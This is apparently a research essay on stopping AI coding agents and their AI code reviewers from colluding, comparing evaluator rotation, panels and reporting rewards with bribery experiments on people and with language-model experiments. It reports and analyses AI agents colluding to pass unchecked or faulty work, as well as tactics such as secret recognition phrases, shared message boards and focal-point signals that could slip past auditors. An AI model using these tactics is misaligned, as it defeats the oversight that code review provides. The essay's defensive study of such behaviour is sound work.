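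### Does a hidden name work like a hidden wage?

Random assignment hides which evaluator will review the code, whereas Ortner and Chassang hide what the monitor stands to lose. Hiding the evaluator's identity can also make it harder to choose a bribe, but only if evaluators differ in what it takes to bribe them. If all 20 are copies of one model with the same instructions and scoring, the worker knows what bribe is needed whichever copy is assigned.

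If the evaluators do differ, the argument also applies to offers that the worker makes before it knows who will read them. The worker then has the same problem as the offender facing unknown wages. Suppose the worker leaves a comment in its code promising a favour to whoever reviews the change. A small favour will persuade only a few evaluators, and any of the others may report it. If the favour is large enough to persuade almost all of them, the worker may lose more by granting it than it gains from the merge.

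But in Ortner and Chassang's model, the offender offers a bribe after meeting the monitor, and the defence still works because the monitor's wage stays secret. By contrast, random assignment no longer makes bargaining harder if the company reveals the evaluator's name when the review begins and the worker knows from past dealings which evaluators will accept a small bribe.

Ortner and Chassang also assume that monitors can't prove what they earn. An accomplice in the pool has good reason to identify itself to the worker, and could do so with a phrase the two had agreed on earlier. An honest evaluator could copy a widely known phrase to trap the worker, but it couldn't copy one it had never seen.

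Undercover policing hides both an officer's identity and incentives. Ortner and Chassang cite Operation Ampscam in New York City, in which police officers posed as inspectors of electrical installations and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. The contractors couldn't tell whether they faced an ordinary inspector or someone much harder to corrupt. The software company could do something similar by adding a few evaluators that look like the rest but earn a large reward for reporting an offer.

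### Detecting collusion from the record

A random draw also makes collusion easier to measure. If workers could choose their evaluators, or if a manager matched them by subject, one evaluator might approve more of a worker's code because it received easier changes. When the company assigns evaluators at random, the changes each one receives from that worker differ only by chance, so a large gap in approval rates must come from the evaluators.

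Suppose evaluator A passes 98% of a worker's changes and the other evaluators pass 80%. The usual approximation for the number of reviews needed on each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.98 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.20] / (0.98 − 0.80)² ≈ 44.

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. With 44 reviews each, evaluator A would reject about one change and the others about nine. The approximation is rough for rates this close to 100%, and a common variant gives 47 reviews.

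With a uniform draw from 20 evaluators, A would reach 44 reviews only after the worker had submitted about 880 changes. By then the other evaluators together would have done far more than 44 reviews, so the company needs fewer from A. If the others' pass rate is firmly established at 80%, 22 reviews by A are enough. An evaluator with an 80% pass rate would pass at least 21 of 22 changes less than 5% of the time, while one with a 98% rate would do so 93% of the time.

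The gap doesn't prove collusion, because A may be lenient towards everyone. The company also has to compare how A treats this worker with how it treats other workers. If the normal rate is 80% everywhere else, detecting the additional leniency takes roughly 120 reviews in each of four groups: A's reviews of this worker and of other workers, and the other evaluators' reviews of the same two. Searching the whole pool for suspicious pairs also takes more reviews. With 50 workers and 20 evaluators there are 1,000 pairs, and a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 50 of them by chance. Correcting for this increases the 44 reviews on each side to about 133.

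The company's overall number of flags is much less informative. Ortner and Chassang prove that changing monitors' incentives can raise or lower reported crime whether actual crime rises or falls, because reported crime depends on both how many people offend and how many monitors report them. If flags fall after the company introduces random assignment, workers may be submitting better code or evaluators may be hiding more faults.

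Comparing approval rates works best against frequent favours. If only 2% of a worker's changes are part of the deal, A's approval rate might rise from 80% to 82%, and the company would need about 6,000 reviews on each side of the comparison to notice. An accomplice could also reject a few sound changes to keep its approval rate normal. To detect this, the company would need to know which changes were faulty, for example by planting known faults in some of them. And if every evaluator passes the same bad code because of a shared disposition, their approval rates will match and the comparison will miss it.

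## Theory of repeated meetings: when rotation breaks an agreement and when it does not

A worker and an evaluator that have agreed to pass faulty code have no third party to enforce the deal. Each will keep to it only if it expects to lose more from its partner's later refusals to cooperate than it gains by cheating now. Rotation makes the two meet less often, so each has less to lose by cheating.

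### When an agreement enforces itself

Suppose the two agents trade favours whenever the software company pairs them. The evaluator passes a faulty change, and the worker does something for the evaluator in return. Each agent gains c per meeting while they both keep the deal. An agent that takes the favour and gives nothing back gains d, which is more than c, but its partner will never deal with it again.

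The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff in this one. A round is one review of the worker's code. The re-meeting probability q is the chance that the company pairs the same two agents in any later round.

Betrayal gains d − c immediately. In every later round it costs the betrayer c with probability q, and the discounted sum of those losses is δqc/(1 − δ). The agreement therefore holds if

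d − c ≤ δqc/(1 − δ).

If c = 1, d = 1.5 and δ = 0.95, betrayal gains 0.5. When the company always pairs the same two agents, q is 1 and the betrayer loses 19, so the agreement holds easily. When the company draws uniformly from ten evaluators, q is 0.1 and the loss is 1.9, which is still almost four times the gain. The loss equals the gain when the pool has 38 evaluators, and the agreement breaks down in larger pools. With fifty evaluators, for example, the loss is only 0.38.

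The company's original pool of ten is thus far too small to break this agreement, and more patient agents would need a much larger one:

| Discount factor δ | Largest pool in which the agreement holds if d = 1.5 | Largest pool if d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 198 | 49 |
| 0.999 | 1,998 | 499 |

Frequent reviews have the same effect as patience. If a worker discounts the future by 5% per day and submits 20 changes a day, its discount factor per review is about 0.997, and the company would need nearly 780 evaluators.

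The last column shows that the company can use a smaller pool if it rewards agents for reporting a side agreement. If the reward raises the gain from betrayal from 1.5 to 3, ten evaluators are enough at δ = 0.95. Panels, by contrast, make an agreement easier to sustain, because drawing three evaluators from fifty triples the chance that a given pair meets again and raises the loss to 1.14. However, an accomplice on a panel can't always get a change through alone, so the favour may be worth less.

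The condition doesn't apply to every deal. If the two sides can exchange favours simultaneously, neither can take one without giving one, so the deal doesn't depend on future meetings. An agent that forgets everything after each review and keeps no notes can't punish a partner for breaking the deal. The threat of losing favours also doesn't restrain an agent that gives no weight to future rounds.

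### Barring recent partners

The company could also bar a pair from meeting again for some time, but this achieves little in a pool of ten. Excluding the three most recent evaluators lowers the betrayer's loss from 1.9 to about 1.7, and a fixed cycle through all ten lowers it to 1.5.

A long bar on recent evaluators works better in a larger pool. With 30 evaluators and a uniform draw, the loss is 0.63 and the agreement holds. If the company excludes the 20 most recent evaluators and draws from the other 10, the loss falls to 0.31 and the agreement breaks down. But the exclusion also raises the worker's chance of guessing its next evaluator from 1 in 30 to 1 in 10.

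### Known and random end dates

Suppose the company announces that evaluator A will review a worker's code exactly ten more times. In the tenth review neither agent has any future favours to lose, so each does best by betraying the other. In the ninth review both know this will happen whatever they do, so keeping the agreement gains them nothing and they betray each other then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier review, so the agreement never starts. Game theorists call this backward induction.

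A random end date has a much weaker effect because there is always some chance of another meeting. It only makes agents less patient. If a fixed pair has a 10% chance of separation after each review, the effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the betrayer still loses 5.9. The agreement would break only if the chance of separation exceeded about 65% per review.

Random endings help more when combined with a random draw. With ten evaluators in the draw, the agreement fails if the company also has a 13% chance after each review of permanently replacing the evaluator and clearing its memory, though neither measure would be enough alone.

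The argument for known end dates assumes that both agents reason all the way back from the last review, which people in laboratory games often don't do. It also assumes that the relationship ends, which it doesn't if evaluator A's successor inherits A's notes. The company should make the end of a pairing certain, but it needn't reveal who comes next.

### What a published schedule gives away

In the example, a fixed cycle needs 22 evaluators to break the agreement, while a uniform draw needs 39. The draw needs more because it sometimes brings two agents back together soon after they last met, and impatient agents value those early meetings most. Judged only by the number of evaluators needed, the company should prefer the cycle.

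But a published cycle lets the two agents schedule favours in advance, besides letting the worker save its faulty changes for its accomplice's turn.

Agents can work out an unpublished schedule if it is regular. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), a field study of vendors selling fish illegally, found that hiding the fish was about 3.5 times as common when visits were frequent and predictable as under the other regimes. Frequent visits gave the vendors more chances to learn the pattern. Coding agents that submit work many times a day would have even more chances.

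Predictable inspections are sometimes better than random ones, though. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle study an employer that pays for inspections and fires a worker caught shirking. In their model, predictable inspections are best if effort mainly produces breakthroughs, and random ones are best if it mainly prevents breakdowns. Code review usually resembles the second case, since the company wants to avoid a faulty merge. The model has no corrupt inspector, however, so it doesn't help with choosing which evaluator to send.

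### Punishment by the rest of the pool

So far only the betrayed partner has retaliated. Under community enforcement, other agents retaliate too.

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that an agreement can survive changes of partner even if agents know only their own experience. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) sets out the model. In every round, members of a fixed population play a prisoner's dilemma with randomly assigned partners. In this game, each player always does better in the short run by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Players can't identify their partners and see only what happens in their own matches. Economists call not cheating "cooperation", which for AI evaluators would mean keeping a corrupt bargain.

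Kandori's players follow a contagion strategy, in which each player cooperates until it sees somebody cheat and then cheats everyone it meets. If one player cheats, the cheating spreads from partner to partner and eventually comes back to that player. Everyone cooperates for fear of starting this process.

For example, suppose fifty coding agents review each other's work in random pairs, with the same payoffs as before and zero for both agents when both cheat. In a rough calculation using average rates of spread, cheating spreads to nearly all of them within about eight rounds. The agent that started it earns about 7 in total, compared with 20 if it had kept to the agreement. This agreement therefore holds with fifty agents, whereas one enforced only by the betrayed partner does not.

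Population size matters much less under contagion because the number of players who cheat roughly doubles in each early round. Wolitzky (2022) explains in the survey *Cooperation in Large Societies* that enforcement by individual partners requires (1 − δ)N to be small, where N is the size of the population. For contagion, it is enough for (1 − δ) log N to be small, and log N grows very slowly.

The threat is believable only if agents will carry it out. An agent that has just seen the first breach might prefer to keep cooperating, because cheating would spread the breakdown and hurt it later. Kandori's solution works if an agent loses enough by cooperating with a cheater, but Pei notes that this loss must become implausibly large as the population grows. A single mistake would also end cooperation permanently.

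Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved both problems by making the punishment milder. After each round, there is some chance of an amnesty that returns every player to cooperation. Ellison sets this chance so that players are only just unwilling to start a breakdown. Once a breakdown is under way, one more act of cheating adds less to its spread, so players are willing to join in. This works for any payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma if players are patient enough, and cooperation recovers from occasional mistakes.

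In the simplest version, everyone watches the same random number to know when an amnesty begins. A company that publishes a fresh random value for each draw would unintentionally provide such a number. Ellison also showed that sufficiently patient players don't need a shared number.

Both results assume that the population is fixed, that players see exactly what their partners did, and that everybody already follows the same strategy. Wolitzky calls the realism of Ellison's strategies debatable and mentions the "missing choreographer" problem, which is that the theory doesn't explain how a large group settles on one pattern of behaviour. Copies of a single model might settle on one more easily than people do, since they are likely to reason alike.

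Workers and evaluators also have different roles, and the prisoner's dilemma may describe only some of their dealings. An evaluator cheated by one worker may have no immediate reason to refuse a favourable deal with the next, in which case the punishment does not spread. *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) shows that two separate populations can still enforce agreements. The solution begins with a long trust-building phase in which breaches go unpunished. An agent that later sees a breach can believe that cheating has already spread widely, which gives it a reason to join the punishment. But agents would have to follow a precise timetable, and they seem unlikely to arrive at one by accident.

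### Shared memory, stable identities and reputation scores

Agents can sustain collusion without contagion if they can find out how a partner treated others. In the earlier condition, q can stand for the chance that a later partner knows about the betrayal and refuses to deal. Suppose there are fifty evaluators, all willing to collude. If only the betrayed evaluator knows, q is 2% and the agreement fails. If it tells one other evaluator, q becomes 4%, the betrayer's loss rises to 0.76 and the agreement holds. If every evaluator reads the same notes, q is 100% and the loss is 19, the same as without rotation.

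Wolitzky describes a similar result for gossip. If partners can discuss the rest of the population before they act, a large group can again sustain cooperation under fairly mild conditions. AI agents could exchange this information through a shared memory file or a message board.

Stable identities let agents attach a reputation to a name. Kandori found that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or licence, that is updated by a fixed rule. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) shows that agents that never meet again can sometimes sustain cooperation with much less information, by seeing only how a partner behaved in two past interactions.

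The company might supply these labels by publishing each evaluator's approval rate. Workers could then see which evaluators keep their bargains, and evaluators could see how their colleagues treat a worker. Letting workers rate evaluators would be riskier, because workers could punish honest evaluators with bad ratings. Wolitzky cites research on eBay from 2006 and 2007 in which sellers often appeared to respond to a buyer's bad rating with one of their own. Since 2008, eBay has not let sellers rate buyers negatively.

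Records are less useful for enforcing a deal when agents control what goes into their own. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024), players choose which signals about their past enter their record. When they play the prisoner's dilemma under this rule, those who expect to stay long enough cheat almost all the time. An automatic log that agents can read but not edit may therefore help colluding agents more than notes they write about themselves.

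New names can also weaken a reputation. An agent that can return as a newcomer never has to accept worse treatment than newcomers get. Wolitzky notes that communities can respond by imposing "dues" on newcomers, such as bad terms at first. Colluding evaluators could similarly demand a few favours from an unfamiliar worker before giving any back. The changing pseudonyms that Idowu and colleagues propose would make collusion harder, but might not end it.

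### Honest evaluators, noise and large pools

Community enforcement is fragile if some agents never take part. In Wolitzky's model of anonymous random matching, each player has a small, independent chance of being someone who always cheats. In a large enough population, cooperation almost disappears, however patient the other players are. When there are already many cheats, one more hardly changes what anybody sees, so the other players can cheat too without noticeable consequences.

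In the company's case, the players who always cheat correspond to honest evaluators, which never keep a corrupt bargain. A few of them scattered through a large pool could therefore undermine collusion among the rest. This is another reason to hide a small number of evaluators with strong incentives to report in the pool.

Cooperation can collapse even when players recognise each other. Wolitzky reports that this happens when (1 − δ)N is large, because each pair then meets too rarely and monitoring everyone individually takes too long for punishment to matter. Extensive gossip can overcome this problem, so separating agents' memories and channels is important even in a large pool. These theorems concern very large populations, however, and don't establish whether fifty evaluators would be enough.

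Noise makes punishment less accurate. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* notes that classic models, including Kandori's, leave out noise, and in its own model, how much cooperation a community can sustain depends on how much noise there is. In code review, a worker may see a rejection because its accomplice broke the deal, because another panel member objected, or because a human overruled the panel. If the company publishes only the final verdict, the worker can't tell these cases apart and may punish a faithful accomplice or let a betrayal pass.

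### Why rotation cannot reach a shared disposition

An evaluator with a shared disposition passes bad work without expecting anything in return. The condition with c, d, δ and q therefore doesn't apply to it, and reducing q to zero wouldn't change its behaviour.

If each of ten evaluators has a 90% chance of passing a particular kind of fault, the fault will pass 90% of the time under a uniform random draw or any rotation schedule. If five evaluators pass it 90% of the time and the other five pass it 10% of the time, it will pass half the time under a uniform draw.

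Panels are less useful than their size suggests if their members make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten language models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. By the usual formula, n judges whose errors have correlation ρ are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For this panel, that is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, which matches the paper's estimate. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a lower ceiling of roughly 2.3 to 3.1, depending on the dataset, with almost no benefit from adding judges beyond the fifth.

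Choosing models from different developers helps, but perhaps less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models share a developer or base architecture, and also when they are more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among their most accurate judges, even when those judges came from different providers.

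Models can also make matching choices without communicating. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models for this ability using focal points, options that stand out enough for people to choose them independently. For instance, two people who must name the same number between 1 and 100 often settle on 1, 50 or 100.

Aharon and colleagues reused questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some instructions told participants to match a partner's choice, while others told them just to pick an option. A score of 1 means two players match about as often as they would by chance, and higher scores mean more matches. On the Amsterdam questions, people scored 1.85 when trying to match and 1.12 when just picking. In the same two conditions, Meta's Llama models scored 2.24 and 2.02, and Alibaba's Qwen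 models scored 1.92 and 1.77.

The scores for simply picking matter most here because they show that the models tended to choose alike even when nobody asked them to coordinate, while people mostly chose differently. Ten evaluators could similarly reach the same lenient verdict without any agreement or intention to match. Models from the same family matched more often, which again favours a varied pool.

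The models sometimes converged on choices people wouldn't expect. Given five years to choose from, people mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number. Models trying to collude might therefore settle on a signal that a human auditor would overlook. But on the Nottingham questions, people were clearly better at matching each other than a mixed group of models was. More reasoning didn't help the models, and one often deliberated at length and then chose the first option on a randomly ordered list.

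These games weaken the assumption that a worker and evaluator must meet or exchange messages before they can settle on a signal. But none of the games involved checking another agent's work, so they don't show that evaluators would use focal points to pass faulty code.

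## Laboratory experiments with people

In anonymous one-off experiments, many subjects send money to a stranger, and many of the strangers send some back even though they gain nothing by it. Repeated-game theory predicts that agents trade fewer favours when they seldom meet the same partner again, but if bribery rests on the kind of reciprocity seen in these experiments, rotation may do little to stop it.

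In June 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff regularly in posts prone to corruption. Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999) tested the idea in a laboratory because its effect is hard to measure in a real administration. Nobody knows how much bribery there was before or after a reform, and governments usually act after a scandal, when officials are more careful anyway.

Abbink had reasons to expect a weak result. Bribery had influenced the choice of Olympic host cities, even though a city and a committee member deal with each other over only one decision. Also, in experiments where people can pay into a common fund, some studies had found that regular partners contributed more than strangers, some had found no difference, and one had found that strangers contributed more.

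### The bribery game

One player is a firm and the other is a public official. For the software company, the firm corresponds to the worker and the official to the evaluator. Each round has up to four steps:

1. The firm can offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the currency of the experiment. Making an offer costs the firm 2 talers, even if the official rejects it.
2. The official accepts or rejects the offer. If the official accepts, the firm pays the amount and the official receives three times as much.
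3. After an accepted bribe, there is a 0.3% chance that the computer disqualifies both players. They lose everything they have earned and sit out the remaining rounds.
4. The official makes an honest or a manipulated decision. A manipulated decision helps the firm but takes 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session.

The table shows what the two players earn in a round if the firm offers nothing or offers 6 talers.

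| | Honest decision | Manipulated decision |
|---|---|---|
| No offer | Firm 36, official 36 | Firm 56, official 30 |
| Offer of 6, rejected | Firm 34, official 36 | Firm 54, official 30 |
| Offer of 6, accepted | Firm 28, official 54 | Firm 48, official 48 |

If the official accepts 6 talers and manipulates the decision, both players earn 12 more than they would have honestly. The other participants lose a total of 48, which is more than any pair can gain. The risk of disqualification is small in one round, but a pair that exchanged a bribe in all 30 rounds would have an 8.6% chance of losing everything.

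In a single round, a self-interested official would never manipulate a decision, because an honest decision always earns the official 6 talers more, whatever the firm has already paid. A firm that expects this would offer nothing. Backward induction extends this prediction to fixed pairs, because participants knew from the instructions that there would be exactly 30 rounds. Standard theory therefore predicts no bribery, whether or not the partners change.

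### Fixed and random pairs

The results for fixed pairs came from an earlier study by Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, in which 18 firms each played all 30 rounds with the same official. In March 1999 Abbink recruited 54 new subjects at the University of Bonn, and the computer paired firms with officials at random in every round. He used the same software and the same instructions, except for the paragraph that explained the pairing. The instructions did not mention bribery and called the two decisions X and Y.

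The average offer fell 43.7%, from 2.93 talers per round in fixed pairs to 1.65 in random pairs. The share of decisions that officials manipulated fell by about two thirds, from 43.3% to 14.3%. Because fewer decisions harmed the other participants, average earnings rose from 29.59 to 32.22 talers per round.

Firms still offered bribes in about a third of the rounds, perhaps partly because they could expect to lose little by bribing a stranger. Officials rarely manipulated a decision without an offer, so they must have done so after roughly 40% of offers. Ignoring the risk of disqualification, a firm whose bribe of 6 talers was sure to be accepted would break even if officials manipulated the decision after exactly 40% of offers. The comparison is rough because officials responded differently to large and small offers, but it suggests that bribery can persist when only a minority of officials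 return favours.

Rotation also seems to have made officials less responsive to bribes. They manipulated fewer decisions after an offer from a stranger than after one from a regular partner. Strangers offered smaller bribes, which might explain part of this gap. When Abbink compared strangers with regular partners separately for low and high offers, the gap remained in both groups, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level. Officials rejected bribes about equally often with and without rotation.

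In fixed pairs, firms offered officials 3.43 talers more on average after a manipulated decision than after an honest one. With random pairs the difference fell to 1.20 talers, but it was positive for 16 of the 18 firms for which Abbink could calculate it (the other nine never saw a manipulated decision). A firm that had paid without getting a manipulated decision therefore tended to offer less to the next official, even though that official had not let it down. Abbink interprets this as firms learning what to expect from officials. Kandori's contagion strategy depends on a similar reaction, in which a player who has been cheated treats the next partner worse.

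### How far the Bonn result can be trusted

The 54 subjects in the random version provide only nine independent observations, because people who play together influence one another. The differences were still significant at the 5% level for offers and the 1% level for manipulated decisions, though both tests were one-sided, meaning they looked only for a reduction. A more serious weakness is that Abbink didn't assign people at random to fixed or changing pairs. The fixed pairs had played earlier, so some of the difference in results could come from differences between the participants.

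The same firm and official also met more often than the subjects had reason to think. The computer divided each session of 18 people into three groups of three firms and three officials, so a firm met each official in its group in one round out of three on average. Abbink didn't tell the subjects about the groups because he wanted them to believe they were playing with a larger population.

A pool of three would be far too small to break a side agreement between patient agents who recognise each other. In the Bonn experiment, an official who took a bribe of 6 talers and decided honestly gained 18 instead of 12, the same ratio as in the earlier example, where even a pool of ten was too small. But the subjects couldn't tell whether they had met their partner before, so a firm couldn't reward or punish a particular official. The experiment therefore tested rotation combined with anonymity. Rotation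 may have a smaller effect if the software company attaches the evaluators' names to their verdicts.

Abbink's *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), the published version of the study, reaches the same conclusion about bribes and manipulated decisions. The experiment leaves out the drawbacks of rotation, such as training costs and the loss of officials' knowledge of their cases.

### Do bribers or officials change their behaviour?

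Rotation can reduce bribery by discouraging offers or by making officials less likely to act on them. Both effects appeared in the Bonn experiment, but later experiments support the effect on officials more consistently.

*Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) reports bribery experiments in both countries. In both, subjects playing officials were less likely to return the favour after a bribe from a stranger than after one from a regular partner, and more likely to keep the money without helping. German subjects playing firms seem to have anticipated this, because they bribed strangers less often and offered smaller amounts. The effect was not significant among Chinese subjects playing firms. That doesn't prove that rotation had no effect on them, but it is a reason not to assume that bribers will adjust as soon as officials become less reliable.

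Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2021), in *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning the favour if they took a bribe. This removes a risk that firms face in Abbink's game, where the official can take the money and then decide honestly. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and so made fewer inefficient decisions.

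Firms kept making offers even though officials rarely accepted them. Fišar and colleagues found this consistent with a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when a mistake costs little. Firms may therefore keep making offers if a rejected offer costs them little.

For the software company, this would mean that workers keep submitting faulty changes and offering favours after rotation begins. The company would then depend on its evaluators to refuse every time. But evaluators could report each offer they refuse, so the company might learn more about its workers than if the offers stopped.

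### Conflicting results and smaller studies

*Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool* (2014) extended and modified Abbink's experiment to test whether the time between rotations matters. Contrary to Abbink's result, bribery was lower without rotation than with it, and the number of rounds between rotations made no difference. Describing the game in economic or political terms didn't significantly change behaviour either. A Czech research database lists the work as a miscellaneous output rather than a journal article, so it carries less weight than the published studies. Still, it suggests that the benefit of rotation may depend on details of the game.

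Nugroho, Winardi and colleagues (2023) tested rotation together with punishment in *An experiment on bribery, tenure duration, and punishment severity*. Thirty-two Indonesian students played ten rounds of a game in which a citizen can bribe an official, who then decides how much money to return. Without punishment, the average bribe was 2.63 in fixed pairs and 1.65 in random pairs. When the experimenters added a 25% chance of an audit that wiped out the earnings of anyone caught, the average was 1.49 in fixed pairs and 1.85 in random pairs, and the difference was no longer significant.

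If this pattern is real, rotation adds little where the chance of an audit already deters bribery, but the evidence is weak. Bribes varied so much that an ordinary test would need nearly 60 observations in each condition to find the first difference significant. The study had only 32 students, so the analysis probably counted each round as a separate observation, even though decisions by the same person are related. The results for money returned are also hard to use because the table gives two different averages for the same condition.

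Researchers have studied panels less than changing partners. Many organisations require two people to approve a decision because they expect a second person to make corruption harder. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared groups with individuals in China and Germany and found more corruption when groups decided, both among those offering bribes and those receiving them. The software company should therefore be cautious about letting panel members discuss a change before they vote. The earlier calculations for panels assumed that each evaluator decides alone, and a group that decides together may behave differently.

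### What the pooled evidence says about rotation

*Public sector reforms and their impact on the level of corruption* (Mugellini, Della Bella and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, combined 29 randomised experiments, 25 in the laboratory and four in the field. Nineteen tested controls and deterrents, such as audits and fines, and ten tested organisational and cultural reforms.

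The review groups rotation with measures as different as ethics training, codes of conduct and decentralisation, and doesn't give a separate estimate for rotation. The combined effect of this group was not statistically significant, while controls and deterrents did reduce corruption. Mugellini and colleagues also divided the measures into six narrower categories, but found no robust results for these.

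The pooled result is therefore weak evidence against rotation. An effective rotation policy could be grouped with an ineffective training course, and the pooled result would not show the difference. The included studies date from 2007 to 2018, so they don't include Abbink's experiment. Mugellini and colleagues caution that short experiments may miss the benefits of organisational and cultural reforms, which can take years to appear. This caution seems to apply more to ethics training than to rotation, because changing partners alters people's incentives immediately.

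In the review, combined measures reduced corruption more than single measures did. A qualitative comparison of the studies also suggested that reporting schemes and leniency for people who report bribery work better alongside rotation. This fits the theory of repeated meetings, since an agent has less reason to protect a partner it may not meet again. But the Indonesian experiment found no added benefit from combining rotation with audits.

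The review also offers some reassurance about using students, because experiments with students gave similar results to those with other participants. It cites a study in which Armantier and Boly ran the same corruption experiment in a Canadian laboratory and in the field in Burkina Faso. Most of the effects were statistically indistinguishable between the two settings after adjustment for individual characteristics. But the participants in both settings were people, so the comparison doesn't show whether AI agents would respond the same way.

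### From students to AI evaluators

A bribery game can isolate the effect of changing partners because the experimenter holds the payoffs, penalties and information constant. To do this, Abbink had to remove most of the ways people organise corruption. His subjects sat in cubicles separated by curtains and learned nothing about what other pairs did. A firm could communicate with an official only through the size of its offer.

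A side channel could change the result considerably. If the firms in Bonn had been able to tell one another which officials returned favours, and to recognise those officials, they could have bribed only them. Each bribe of 6 talers would then have gained a firm 12, whereas firms roughly broke even when they bribed an unknown official. AI agents may find such a channel, as the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 test did when they set up their message board.

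The subjects couldn't build reputations either, because nobody could connect an official with past decisions. An official who always kept bargains therefore attracted no more bribes from new partners than one who never did. A company that publishes evaluators' names and approval rates would lose this protection.

The subjects also differed in their attitudes to returning favours. Abbink expected rotation to work partly because a firm can't easily predict how an unfamiliar official will behave. That uncertainty largely disappears if the evaluators are copies of one model with the same prompt.

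## Experiments with language-model agents

Rotation reduced bribery among the students in Abbink's experiment, but AI agents may respond differently to a new partner. Cahyono tested this by replacing one agent in each pair of AI agents that had begun to accept each other's work unchecked. The change reduced collusion, but the remaining agents mostly kept accepting work unchecked, and many of the new agents learned to do the same while accepting work was still rewarded.

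### A rule that the agents could not follow

Cahyono borrowed the game from Shi, Zhang and Yang, who had found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. Two agents, Alice and Bob, play a series of episodes. In each episode, both check a Python function against its specification and record whether it has a bug. They then exchange evidence, and each accepts or rejects the other's answer, so each agent is both worker and evaluator.

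The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has received its partner's complete log, a record of every tool call the partner made. But the logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, and each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters. No agent can receive a complete log, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept.

The reward favours acceptance. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on its partner's answer is correct, and another 10 if the partner's verdict on its own answer is correct. If each answer is right nine times out of ten, two agents that accept each other's work earn an average of 18 points each per episode, while two that reject each other's work earn 2.

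With these numbers, accepting earns an agent 8 points more on average than rejecting, whatever its partner does. Neither agent can gain by betraying the other, so unlike the exchange of favours in the theory of repeated meetings, their arrangement doesn't depend on a threat of future punishment. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect that separating the pair would end the arrangement.

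Cahyono used OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each pair played for reward until both agents had accepted in two episodes. Cahyono then saved the pair's history and resumed it several times, usually for five more episodes, changing one thing each time. Each model had 15 saved histories. Pairs that never received a reward did not collude in any of the 150 episodes per model, so any collusion after the reward stopped was left over from the rewarded period.

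### Replacing one agent

To replace an agent, Cahyono erased its memory and kept its name. The table shows the results over the next five episodes. "Joint acceptance" is the share of episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change to the pair | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stopped, one agent replaced: verdicts in which the remaining agent accepted | 73% | 99% | 56% |
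| Reward stopped, one agent replaced: verdicts in which the newcomer accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continued, no replacement: joint acceptance | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continued, one agent replaced: joint acceptance | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward continued, both agents replaced: joint acceptance | 12% | 79% | 16% |

When the reward stopped, replacing one agent ended joint acceptance in every run, because the new agent always rejected. The remaining agent still accepted most of the unverified work it received. Cahyono also told GPT-6-Luna agents that their partner was new and remembered nothing. They still accepted 73% of the time and never mentioned the replacement in the 146 explanations they gave for their verdicts.

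Joint acceptance matters less to the software company, where only the evaluator decides whether a change merges. The relevant rates would be the remaining agent's 73%, 99% and 56% if the company replaced only the worker, but the newcomer's 0% if it replaced the evaluator with a fresh one. The company should therefore rotate its evaluators, not only its workers.

The newcomers also seem to have made some of their partners stricter. After the reward stopped, GPT-6-Luna agents accepted 88% of the time alongside their old partners and 73% alongside newcomers. For Gemini agents, the rate fell from 100% to 56%.

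### When the reward continues

The results with the reward still on may be more useful, because a company can't always remove the incentive to approve work. When Cahyono replaced one agent, the new pair jointly accepted at least twice within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, all 15 DeepSeek runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. When Cahyono replaced both agents, this happened in 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs, all 15 DeepSeek runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs. Leaving one colluding agent in place therefore made collusion return faster in GPT-6-Luna and Gemini. DeepSeek agents colluded this quickly in every run even when both were new, so this measure could not show a faster return.

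The same runs also contain the best evidence for rotation. Replacing one agent cut joint acceptance from 78% to 33% with GPT-6-Luna, from 100% to 79% with DeepSeek and from 97% to 49% with Gemini. Part of this reduction came from the first episode after the replacement, in which no pair accepted jointly. Without that episode, the rates were about 41%, 98% and 62%. The replacement delayed DeepSeek's collusion by about one episode and had a more lasting effect on the other two models, at least over the short period that Cahyono observed.

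Fresh evaluators were also stricter than experienced ones while the reward continued. They accepted 40%, 79% and 49% of the time, compared with 75%, 99% and 81% for evaluators that had kept their memories. The fresh evaluators' rates would probably have risen further with more rewarded episodes.

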